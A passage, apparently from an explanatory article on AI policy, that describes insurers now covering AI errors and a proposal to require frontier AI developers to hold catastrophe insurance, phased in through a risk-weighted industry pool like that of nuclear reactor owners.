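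Specialists have begun to sell the missing cover in small amounts. Munich Re insures companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses from AI errors, and AIUC, a start-up, audits AI agents before offering policies of up to $50 million. These products show that insurers will inspect AI systems for a fee. The policies mostly cover frequent, modest failures, which insurers can learn to price from experience, but no one has such experience with AI catastrophes.

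If a legislature required $33 billion of coverage tomorrow, it might effectively ban frontier models. Weil would accept that outcome for a developer that could persuade neither an insurer nor its investors that its model was safe enough. A gentler rule would first require only the coverage the market can supply and raise the requirement over time, while developers pooled the rest as reactor owners do. A $16 billion pool, the same size as the reactor owners' pool, would be enough to justify the advanced program in this example but not the comprehensive one. The pool would work only if each developer's contribution reflected its own safety record. If ten developers shared every loss equally, each would save only a tenth of the losses its precautions prevented.
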